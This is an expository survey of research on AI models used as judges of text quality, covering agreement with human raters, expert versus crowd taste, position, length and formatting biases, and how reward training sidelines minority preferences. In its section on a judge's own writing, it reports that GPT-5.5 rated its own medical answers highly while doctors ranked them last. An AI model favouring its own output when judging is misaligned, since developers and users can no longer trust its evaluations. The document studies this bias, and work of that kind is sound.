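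In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, agreement rose when the judge replaced a person. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge may be better than another rater from the same pool. That is reasonable for training a model towards one target, but a judge can also raise agreement by ignoring a minority. Suppose 80 of 100 readers always prefer the shorter email and 20 always prefer the fuller one. If the emails appear in random order, human panels have an agreement score of 0.36. Replacing one person with a judge that always picks the shorter email raises the score to 0.52, so the judge passes easily even though it never picks the email that the 20 readers prefer. The Alternative Annotator Test has the same property. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a judge that always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score.

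To check for this, Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately within each group of raters. They tried it on the conversational safety data, where 123 raters had each labelled every conversation. The raters had also reported their age, education, gender and race, which were used to sort them into 13 overlapping groups. Four judges had passed for the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, passed in all 13 groups. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

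These failures were narrow, with quantiles only slightly below zero, and running 13 tests on a judge makes a chance failure more likely. They justify collecting more labels from Latinx raters but don't prove that the judges misread those raters. Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to compare on questions of style, since people who like short emails probably don't share an age or a race.

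When there are no group labels, the researchers suggest an equivalence test, in which a judge also fails if it *raises* agreement by more than the margin. This test would catch the judge that always picks the shorter email, but it needs far more data. Even with 300 items, simulated judges exactly as noisy as the raters passed only 52% of the time.

### When several ratings are acceptable

Both tests treat each rater's label as the rater's full judgment. But a rater who has to answer yes or no may think either answer is fair. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing a choice in such cases can lead researchers to pick the wrong AI judge.

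Suppose 100 people must answer yes or no when asked whether a two-line email to a landlord is friendly. Forty think it clearly is, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If the undecided people split evenly, the count is 55 yes to 45 no. If they all say no when in doubt, it is 40 to 60, and the majority label flips although nobody's opinion has changed. An AI judge with the same mix of opinions but a habit of saying yes when in doubt would then look wrong. The yes-or-no answers can't show how many people were undecided, because a count of 55 to 45 could also come from 55 people who are sure the email is friendly and 45 who are sure it isn't.

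Guerdan and colleagues' remedy is to ask raters for every rating they consider reasonable, and to compare how often people and the judge include each one. They tested it with eight models from 2025 or earlier on 11 rating tasks, including the fluency, relevance and toxicity of texts. The models differed widely in how they settled doubtful cases. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced-choice human labels and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Against the sets of reasonable ratings, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions about which texts to block.

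The human side of this comparison is partly hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to infer which ratings each person would have accepted, so they assumed a range of rates at which a rater who said no would also have accepted yes. They took that range from the models' behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that forced choices can badly misrank judges, but not how often this happens with real raters.

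The simplest fix is to tell raters what to do when in doubt, for example by adding a "maybe" option for single texts or a "tie" option for pairs. If forced-choice labels already exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters both to pick one rating and to list every acceptable rating for a small subset. In their experiments, about 100 items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data. Listing every acceptable rating takes raters more effort, and the method works only for fixed options, not continuous scores. For the landlord emails, a "tie" option would be enough if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever they would be happy to send either reply.

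## Do AI judges follow the taste of experts or of ordinary raters?

On one set of news summaries, one AI judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with expert ratings and 0.04 with crowd ratings. On chatbot replies, though, AI judges have agreed slightly more with crowd raters than with experts.

### Chatbot replies

In MultiPref, two crowd raters and two screened experts in the subject rated each pair of replies. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two raters within each group agreed. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where only one group called a tie, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

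Some of this disagreement would occur even if experts and crowd raters had the same taste. Suppose that in every pair of replies, 80% of each group prefers the same one. Two experts would then both choose that reply 64% of the time and both choose the other 4% of the time, as would two crowd raters. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowd raters do too, the groups would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. So the 9.2% shows how much a single verdict depends on who happens to give it, but it doesn't prove that experts want something different.

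MultiPref contains replies from six models, and the experts ranked the models in the same order as the crowd did. Jha argues that this was partly luck. Switching from one group to the other changed the models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points. Two adjacent models swap places only if the changes in their win rates differ by more than the gap between them, and that difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The five gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one model would move was 28%.

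Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be about 2.2 points apart. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have roughly a 20% chance of swapping, which leaves a 14% chance that none does. This matches Jha's estimate of an 86% chance that at least one model moves. The estimate assumes that the changes are independent between models, and Jha had only six models to check that with. A swap between neighbours is a fairly small error. But many public rankings list dozens of models with tiny gaps between them, so a stable ranking of six models is weak evidence that those rankings are stable.

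Jha then had three open models (two Qwen models and one from Google's Gemma family) judge a separately drawn sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. On the pairs where a judge gave the same verdict both times, all three agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. This lean is small, and it shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when Jha counted all the pairs. For two of the judges, a difference of zero was then within the margin of error.

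It is unclear why the judges lean toward the crowd's taste. Jha first suspected noise in the labels, but that should have made the most consistent judge lean the most, and that judge leaned the least. The judges may instead have picked up the crowd's taste in training, since developers often buy preference data from crowd raters. Jha couldn't test this without knowing what data the three models were trained on.

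### News summaries

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed more with experts than with crowd raters on the coherence, relevance and factual consistency of news summaries. The models scored summaries from SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three summarization experts and five crowd raters had scored each summary from 1 to 5 for those three qualities and for fluency. On the three qualities, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.47 to 0.65 between judge and experts, at least 0.41 higher than between the same judge and the crowd.

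Fluency was the exception, with a negative alpha between the experts and both judges. The experts gave 86% of the summaries full marks for fluency, and the judges were much harsher. One possible reason is that the summaries are all in lower case and the judges had instructions to penalise formatting problems. The judges still tended to give higher scores to the summaries that the experts found more fluent.

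Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, ran a similar test with an older Qwen model and also compared the human panels with each other. These are the correlations:

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowd rater and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
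| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Human experts didn't match the crowd either, so there was little reason to expect the judge to. A larger judge might not match it any better. When Narayanan went from the smallest Qwen model to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

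The last column shows that the crowd raters agreed with each other quite well, so they were not clicking at random. But their scores had no detectable connection with which system had written the summary, and depended partly on which article it summarized. Perhaps they were rating how interesting or readable the news story was. They also gave similar scores on all four criteria, which suggests they were scoring an overall impression rather than judging each criterion separately.

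### Why the two results differ

The choice of judge probably isn't the main reason, since both sets of experiments used Qwen and Gemma models, though not the same versions. The human panels differed much more. In MultiPref, the crowd's verdicts ranked the models in the same order as the experts' did, so the crowd was clearly responding to differences between the replies. In SummEval, the crowd's scores didn't separate good summarization systems from bad ones.

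MultiPref's two experts also disagreed with each other on half of all pairs. SummEval's experts at first agreed less than the crowd did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. Their alpha rose to 0.71 after they saw each other's scores and scored the summaries again, which the crowd did not do. The "expert taste" that the judges matched was therefore partly a result of this second round, and a crowd that went through the same process might have ended up closer to it.

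The task may also matter. MultiPref asks raters which reply is better overall, while SummEval asks them to score texts on criteria with written definitions. A judge that follows the definitions closely will resemble raters who do the same, and those are more likely to be experts. Without definitions, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be closer to ordinary raters' taste. This explanation seems plausible, but testing it would require the same experts and ordinary raters to judge the same texts both ways.

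Better screening may not bring crowd raters' judgments in line with experts'. *A Needle in a Haystack*, a 2022 paper on recruiting crowd raters, reports that carefully selected workers agreed strongly with each other but less with experts than the researchers had hoped.

### Fiction and medical answers

Experts and lay readers can disagree outright about fiction. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 trained writers, nearly all from leading American writing programmes, to write short passages in the style of well-known authors. Three language models from 2024 got the same instructions and examples. The writers, who never judged their own passages, and 131 college-educated lay readers then compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. By majority vote on each of 150 pairs, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the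 time and the lay readers 44.0% of the time.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and whether a passage explained too much. One lay reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division among 101 readers in five earlier datasets. They trained a small model to predict each reader's choices from 17 measurable features of the stories, then grouped the readers by which features mattered most. Readability and rich vocabulary mattered most in a group of mostly lay readers, while theme, rhetorical variety and emotional development mattered more in a group of mostly experts. But each dataset had only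 one kind of reader, so part of the difference may come from the stories.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon next fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. On 90 new pairs, the trained writers preferred the AI passage 62.2% of the time and the lay readers 68.9% of the time, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. But *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger version with 516 lay readers, in which a significant difference remained. In that version, a trained writer had an estimated 58% chance of preferring the fine-tuned model's passage, and a lay reader had a 70% chance. Fine-tuning seems to have removed much of what the writers disliked, but the two groups still seem to differ in taste.

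Neither version included AI judges. The limited evidence suggests that AI judges of fiction are not close to experts. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that the scores of three early models had almost no correlation with expert assessments of short stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge strongly favoured AI stories that people found about as good as human ones.

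For medical answers, the relevant expertise is in medicine rather than writing. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that other doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The doctors judged them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

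The doctors put OpenEvidence first on all five criteria, and the AI judges generally agreed, but they disagreed with the doctors about the order of the other three systems. Four systems make six pairs, so five criteria give 30 pairs to order. The reported rank correlations imply that Gemini ordered 22 of them as the doctors did, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 12. Guessing would match about 15. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, while the doctors put them last on every criterion. Combining the three judges didn't help, as the panel matched the doctors on 14 pairs.

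These doctors are an imperfect standard too. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participants, though the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only about 1% of the doctors it contacted completed the survey. Feng and colleagues also cite a study in *Nature Medicine* that used 12 doctors from one institution and different questions, and reached the opposite conclusion about specialised tools. Two panels of experts can apparently disagree about which kind of system is better, so saying that doctors validated a result is not much more precise than saying that humans did.

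### Whose taste should count?

For everyday text, there is a good case for following ordinary raters. The email about the boiler has to be clear to the landlord, who is probably not a trained writer, and leave him in a good mood. If most people like the warmer reply, a novelist who finds it overwritten has a minority taste. Experts may also share preferences that have little to do with quality. The writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment were judging passages by people with the same training, and one of the judges said that creative writing programmes push students to write in a "very specific and sort of odd way". Their preference for the human passages may have been partly a preference for that style.

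The case for experts is that they notice faults that other readers feel only later, or feel but cannot name. David Hume made this argument in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", using a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good but tastes slightly of leather, and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and a key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. Hume thought good critics acquire this sensitivity through practice and comparison, and that their joint verdict sets the standard of taste.

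Clichés are a plausible equivalent of the key. A stock phrase may charm a reader who meets it for the first time, but someone who has read a thousand stories recognises it at once. The trained writers could often point to the line that bothered them, and they agreed with each other far more than the lay readers did. In the larger version of the experiment, the writers tended to mark down passages that a software detector identified as AI writing. Clichés and related features of style explained about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. This is some evidence that the writers were reacting to specific faults, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

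In Hume's story, the key found in the barrel proves the expert tasters right. The equivalent for prose would be lay readers coming to share the experts' complaints after reading more of the same model's writing. A researcher could test this by giving lay readers fifty passages from one model over a few weeks and comparing their preferences before and after. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay readers judged short passages without any such follow-up, so their verdicts can't show whether the appeal lasts. If it fades, first impressions are the wrong target even by the lay readers' own standard. That would matter more for a model that writes to the same landlord for ten tenants than for one that writes a single email.

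For medical answers, the experts and the ordinary readers are largely the same people, because tools like OpenEvidence are used by doctors. If an AI judge ranks these tools differently than the doctors do, its ranking can't be defended as the taste of a wider public.

Hume also accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. He wrote that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that it would be pointless to argue against any of these preferences. The choice between a two-line email and a ninety-word one is probably a preference of this kind, so a panel of novelists has no more authority over it than the landlord does.

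## What sways AI judges besides quality?

An AI judge that prefers the longer of two emails to a landlord may share most readers' taste. To find out whether it is biased, researchers need people's verdicts on the same pairs. If readers choose the longer email 65% of the time and the judge chooses it 80% of the time, only the extra 15 percentage points are bias. But a verdict that depends on the order of the emails is a fault whatever readers prefer, because swapping the emails changes neither of them.

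Longer texts usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too, so a fair test of length has to hold those differences constant. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* does this for citations and content across 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with one statistical model of researchers' votes and another of each AI judge's. Length had no clear effect on the researchers' choices, but three of the four judges favoured longer answers. The judges shared other preferences with the researchers but held them more strongly. When an answer cited a wider range of sources (by one standard deviation), its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points with researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. Adding an instruction meant to counter the length preference changed at most 3% of the judges' decisions, so the usual instruction to ignore length may do very little.

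### Order of presentation

To measure the effect of order, researchers show a judge each pair of texts twice, swapping the order the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Position bias is how far the judge's rate of choosing the text shown first departs from 50%. If the judge must always choose, position bias is half the difference between the share of pairs on which it picks whichever text is shown first both times and the share on which it picks whichever is shown second both times. A judge that picks by first position on 10% of pairs and by second position on another 10% therefore has a flip rate of 20% but a position bias of zero.

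Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, the newest from spring 2026. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder benchmark. Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be very consistent and still badly biased.

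Order matters more when the texts are close in quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, kept the summaries to about the same length, and had four judges choose between them. The judges changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was swapped. Which position they favoured depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%. When the article came last, it picked the first both times on 7% and the second both times on 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they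 can't tell which text is better.

This would also explain why the same judge can look fair on one test and unfair on another. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot replies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent verdicts by the same model on news summaries. In 794 of them, the model picked whichever summary came second, and in one it picked whichever came first.

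Allowing ties does not reliably make judges more consistent when the order of the summaries is swapped. In the *Guardian* experiment, a tie option alone made verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings, because judges called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Combining the tie option with a written, criterion-by-criterion analysis of each summary cut inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. Much of this reduction came from judges calling a tie in both orders. They picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs. Nobody checked whether readers also found the tied summaries equal.

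Presentation order is the easiest of these problems to manage. If each text appears first half the time, a judge's fixed preference for one position favours no writer. Swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for a certain length or format, because those are features of the text itself.

### Length

Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the summaries' lengths, the longer one won 74% of the pairs with a clear winner, and the winner was 13 or 14 words longer on average. Afterwards, the average gap was about one word and the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original preference for longer summaries may reflect good judgment, because a longer summary can include more of the article.

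*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tried to rule out that explanation by having a model expand 50 short answers to almost three times their length, on average, without adding facts. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter version (−0.12). In another 25 pairs, the judges compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they can detect when extra length is useful.

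Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, two of the models that favoured padding in Soumik's test. One reason may be that ordinary chatbot replies differ in many ways that matter more than length, whereas padded pairs differ in little else. Still, correlations so close to zero are surprising, because the fuller of two replies is often better, so even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length. Norman and colleagues used one prompt and switched off the newer models' reasoning, and they warn against concluding that length bias is solved.

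Soumik counted a tie as the correct verdict on the padded pairs, but no one collected readers' opinions of them. Some readers like a fuller answer, as the Reddit votes on short stories suggested, so the scores measure the judges' preferences but not how far these differ from readers'.

### Formatting

For formatting, Soumik did make that comparison. He had a model write 50 answers twice, once in plain prose and once in markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and bullet points. The judges saw each pair in both orders. He then took 30 of the pairs and asked two people which version they would rather read and use. They chose the formatted one 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it far more often, by 17 to 40 percentage points:

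| Judge | Formatting score, all topics | Formatting score, creative writing | Chose formatted version (30 pairs) | Gap from people, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.25 | 97% | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.40 | 90% | +33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 0.00 | 83% | +27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.10 | 73% | +17 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.45 | 53% | −3 |

(The formatting score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one.)

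The human sample was only two people, one of them Soumik himself. They agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, and the margin of error on their 57% is about 13 points either way. Llama's 73% is just outside that range. But Llama called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs, which the two people never did, and it chose the plain version only 3% of the time. The Gemini models' preference is too strong for the small sample to explain.

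The preference for formatting also depends on the subject. The Gemini models and Claude chose the formatted version of maths answers almost every time. Headings and lists may well make such answers easier to follow. The preference was much weaker for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose. A judge of short stories therefore has less of this bias than a judge of general helpfulness. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may behave differently.

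### Higher agreement, same biases

Soumik also tested nine ways of reducing bias, using 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench with human verdicts. In the most successful method, the judge reasoned step by step and scored five criteria, then repeated this with the answers in the opposite order. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama gained 4.5 points, but the gain was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed.

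Some of these gains probably come from how the method handles ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% ties without the method and 16% with it. On a second benchmark, one reply is always clearly better, so a tie is always wrong. The method cut Llama's agreement with the correct answers there from 66.5% to 53.5% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 65.3%. Step-by-step reasoning with the replies shown in only one order did better on that benchmark, raising Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%.

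The combined remedy also barely changed the preference for formatting. Claude's score rose from 0.68 to 0.73 even as its agreement with people improved by 11.5 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. Reasoning alone reduced the scores to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini. The combined remedy also gave GPT-4o and Claude a preference for padding that they hadn't had before. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. A higher agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a particular bias has gone.

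### A judge's own writing

Self-preference is harder to measure than a preference for bullet points, because a strong model may choose its own text because that text is better. Here too, the model's ratings have to be compared with those of other readers of the same texts. The clearest case so far is GPT-5.5's high rating of its own medical answers, which doctors had ranked last. Zarei and colleagues found nothing similar in GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI that wrote some of the summaries and also judged them. Overall, it rated its own summaries no more favorably than the other three judges did. But those judges were also models, and if all four favored its style more than people do, this comparison would not show it.

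Hiding the writer's name doesn't solve the problem. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single text with no list of candidates and asked which company's model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It did much worse with other companies' models and usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. A judge that favoured Claude's style might favour Kimi's as well. The experiment tested only recognition, and a judge that can recognise its own text when asked may not use that ability when choosing the better of two texts.

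An AI judge might favour its own writing without recognising it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that this self-preference is part of a wider preference for predictable text, meaning text to which the judge assigns a high probability. A model's own writing is predictable to it almost by definition, and other models' writing often is too. If that suggestion is right, an AI judge would favour AI prose in general over human prose.

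### AI stories and human stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compares AI judges with people on this question. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi took 100 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five recent models write another 100. Without knowing who wrote each story, 115 volunteers rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including originality, surprise and overall creativity. The two groups of stories received similar ratings. The AI stories scored slightly higher on most dimensions, but the difference was statistically significant only for authenticity (3.50 against 3.27) and elaboration, or richness of detail (3.54 against 3.17).

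The AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 dimensions. It gave all of them full marks for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity. The gap was small for creativity, where the human stories averaged 4.90, but larger for novelty, where they averaged 4.20 and the AI stories 4.90. People, unlike the judge, rated the human stories slightly higher on surprise.

The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories among themselves. Tutone and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, and found values of 0.31 for elaboration (the best result), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These figures are low partly because each story had only about two human ratings, which made the averages noisy, and because the judge's scores for surprise were bunched near 5.

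The judge was a single open model, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, so the result may not hold for stronger models. The AI and human stories were also written for different prompts. But people read the same stories and saw little difference, so the large gap in the model's judgments is good evidence of its bias.

Predictability is less clearly the cause. The judge gave less predictable stories lower scores on every dimension, even surprise. This pattern held among the human stories but not the AI ones. People also rated less predictable stories slightly lower, so they seem to share some of this preference.

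### Does training teach a taste for predictable prose?

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on example answers and then on preferences between answers, which tends to make its prose more predictable. The same training might also teach the model to reward predictable prose when it judges writing. It would then give no credit for more original writing and might even mark it down. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training.

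Each of the seven copies wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure predictability, the researchers fed each story to the untrained model from the other family, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They then averaged the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each next token. A token with a probability of 50% counts as 0.69 and one with a probability of 10% as 2.30, so a lower average means a more predictable story. Training lowered the average by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr's.

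Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Untrained models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed the two stories followed by an unfinished sentence and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories and estimated how the judge's choice shifted as one story became more predictable, with length held constant.

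When judges were asked to choose the better story, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one had grown by even one percentage point. Ten prompts leave a lot of uncertainty, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated 95% upper bounds on the growth, which were 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differ most in predictability. On those most different pairs, a judge that chose the more predictable story half the time before training would choose it no more than about 55% of the time afterwards.

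This doesn't contradict the results for Llama 3.3, which came from a finished model comparing AI stories with human ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the change during training, and used only stories written by models. A judge could already prefer AI prose before this training starts. OLMo-2's untrained judge favoured predictable stories by about 2.6 points, and the data don't rule out that this preference doubled during training. Judges could also prefer AI stories for a shared trait other than predictability, such as polish.

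A cleaner test would use pairs of stories that differ in predictability but not in quality, and the researchers tried to make some with Zephyr. When they asked it for an improbable story, it wrote about apocalypses and last phone calls, and the results were as predictable as before. Making its word choice more random made the stories less predictable, but one of the four they checked contradicted itself, and all four ordinary stories were better. They also tried picking out the least predictable of its ordinary stories, but two of the four they sampled were broken. Reading blind, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs, so a judge that did the same would not be showing bias.

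### When "creative" stops working

Before relying on the judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that each could tell a story from the same words in random order. When asked which was better, every copy chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was *more creative*, the two untrained copies chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but every trained copy failed. OLMo-2's three trained copies chose it 47% or 48% of the time, mostly because they answered "A" whichever text came first. After its first stage of training, Zephyr confidently chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers think it treated "creative" as "unusual".

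Larger models may not make this mistake, but testing a criterion on ruined text takes little effort and would catch it. Even when the criterion was "better", the judges noticed that a story answered the wrong prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

Training also strengthened some familiar biases. When judging which story was more "creative", both model families favoured longer stories more than before, and the order of the stories affected their answers more. When judging which was "better", Zephyr's preference for longer stories grew, while OLMo-2 shifted towards shorter ones.

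### Prose from reasoning models

Some judges strongly favour fiction by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of short stories. In 40 pairs, one story is by the reasoning model GPT-5 and the other by the older GPT-4o. In the other 20, one is by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the other by DeepSeek-V3. Seven students of English or psychology chose between the stories in each pair. A panel of open models scored each story separately for qualities such as empathy and authenticity, and the story with the higher average won.

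The reasoning models got 55.2% of the students' votes but won 59 of the judge's 60 comparisons (98.3%). Part of the gap could arise because a judge that follows the majority never picks the minority's choice. That can't explain the DeepSeek pairs, though, where R1 got only 42.9% of the votes and the judge chose it in 19 of 20. The seven students barely agreed with each other, so their lean towards V3 could be chance, but they clearly didn't share the judge's consistent preference for R1.

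Sentence length explains part of the pattern. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. The students also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, so the judge's preference partly matches theirs. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of similar length, so something else must explain the judge's preference between those two. It probably wasn't predictability, because the reasoning models' stories were less predictable than the others when measured with one of the judging models. Self-preference is also unlikely, since most of the judging models came from the Llama family and predate reasoning models.

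The same panel had passed a reasonable check before this experiment. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with average human ratings on an older set of 97 stories. Those stories included work by much weaker models, so the differences in quality were larger and easier to detect.

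## What happens to preferences that most raters do not share?

Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer concise replies and 40 prefer warm ones. An AI judge that always picks the concise reply agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. If a developer trains a chatbot to maximise the judge's score, the chatbot learns to write concisely every time, and the preference of the other 40 readers has no effect on its replies.

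If 40 of 100 readers prefer a warm style and 60 prefer another, a chatbot that always uses the majority's style gives 60% of readers what they prefer. If it instead wrote warmly 40% of the time, a random reader would get their preferred style only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A chatbot that adapted to each reader's taste could please all 100, which is the idea behind personalised judges. Without information about individual readers, it does best on average by following the majority.

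Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer a warm reply, and the AI evaluator always favors the majority's choice. The harm depends on whether the same 40 people are in the minority each time. If they are, they never get the warmth they want. If the minority changes from reply to reply, everyone gets their preferred style about 60% of the time.

### Fitting one score to two tastes

Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer a concise reply and the other 40 always prefer the alternative. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their votes scores the concise reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each picked the concise reply 60% of the time. Unless the data records who cast each vote, nobody can tell from the score whether the same 40 people are always outvoted.

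A lead of 0.41 is small, but training can magnify it. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting from its starting model, and a weight β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model writes both styles equally often, the best trade-off between score and penalty makes the odds of a concise reply e^(0.41/β) to 1. The chatbot therefore reproduces the 60/40 split when β = 1, but writes concisely 98% of the time when β = 0.1.

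Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from mixed votes in general. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's data, such as who the rater is. They proved that if votes are unlimited and every pair of replies is equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by its average chance of beating each of the others.

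The Borda count gives the same result as majority rule when there are only two replies, but it can differ when there are three. For example, we could add a reply C to the two replies to the landlord, A (two lines) and B (warm), where C is B with a second apology that nobody likes. The 60 readers who prefer concise replies would rank them A, B, C, and the 40 who prefer warm ones would rank them B, C, A.

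| Reply | Share of readers who prefer it to each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (to B), 60% (to C) | 60% |
| B | 40% (to A), 100% (to C) | 70% |
| C | 40% (to A), 0% (to B) | 20% |

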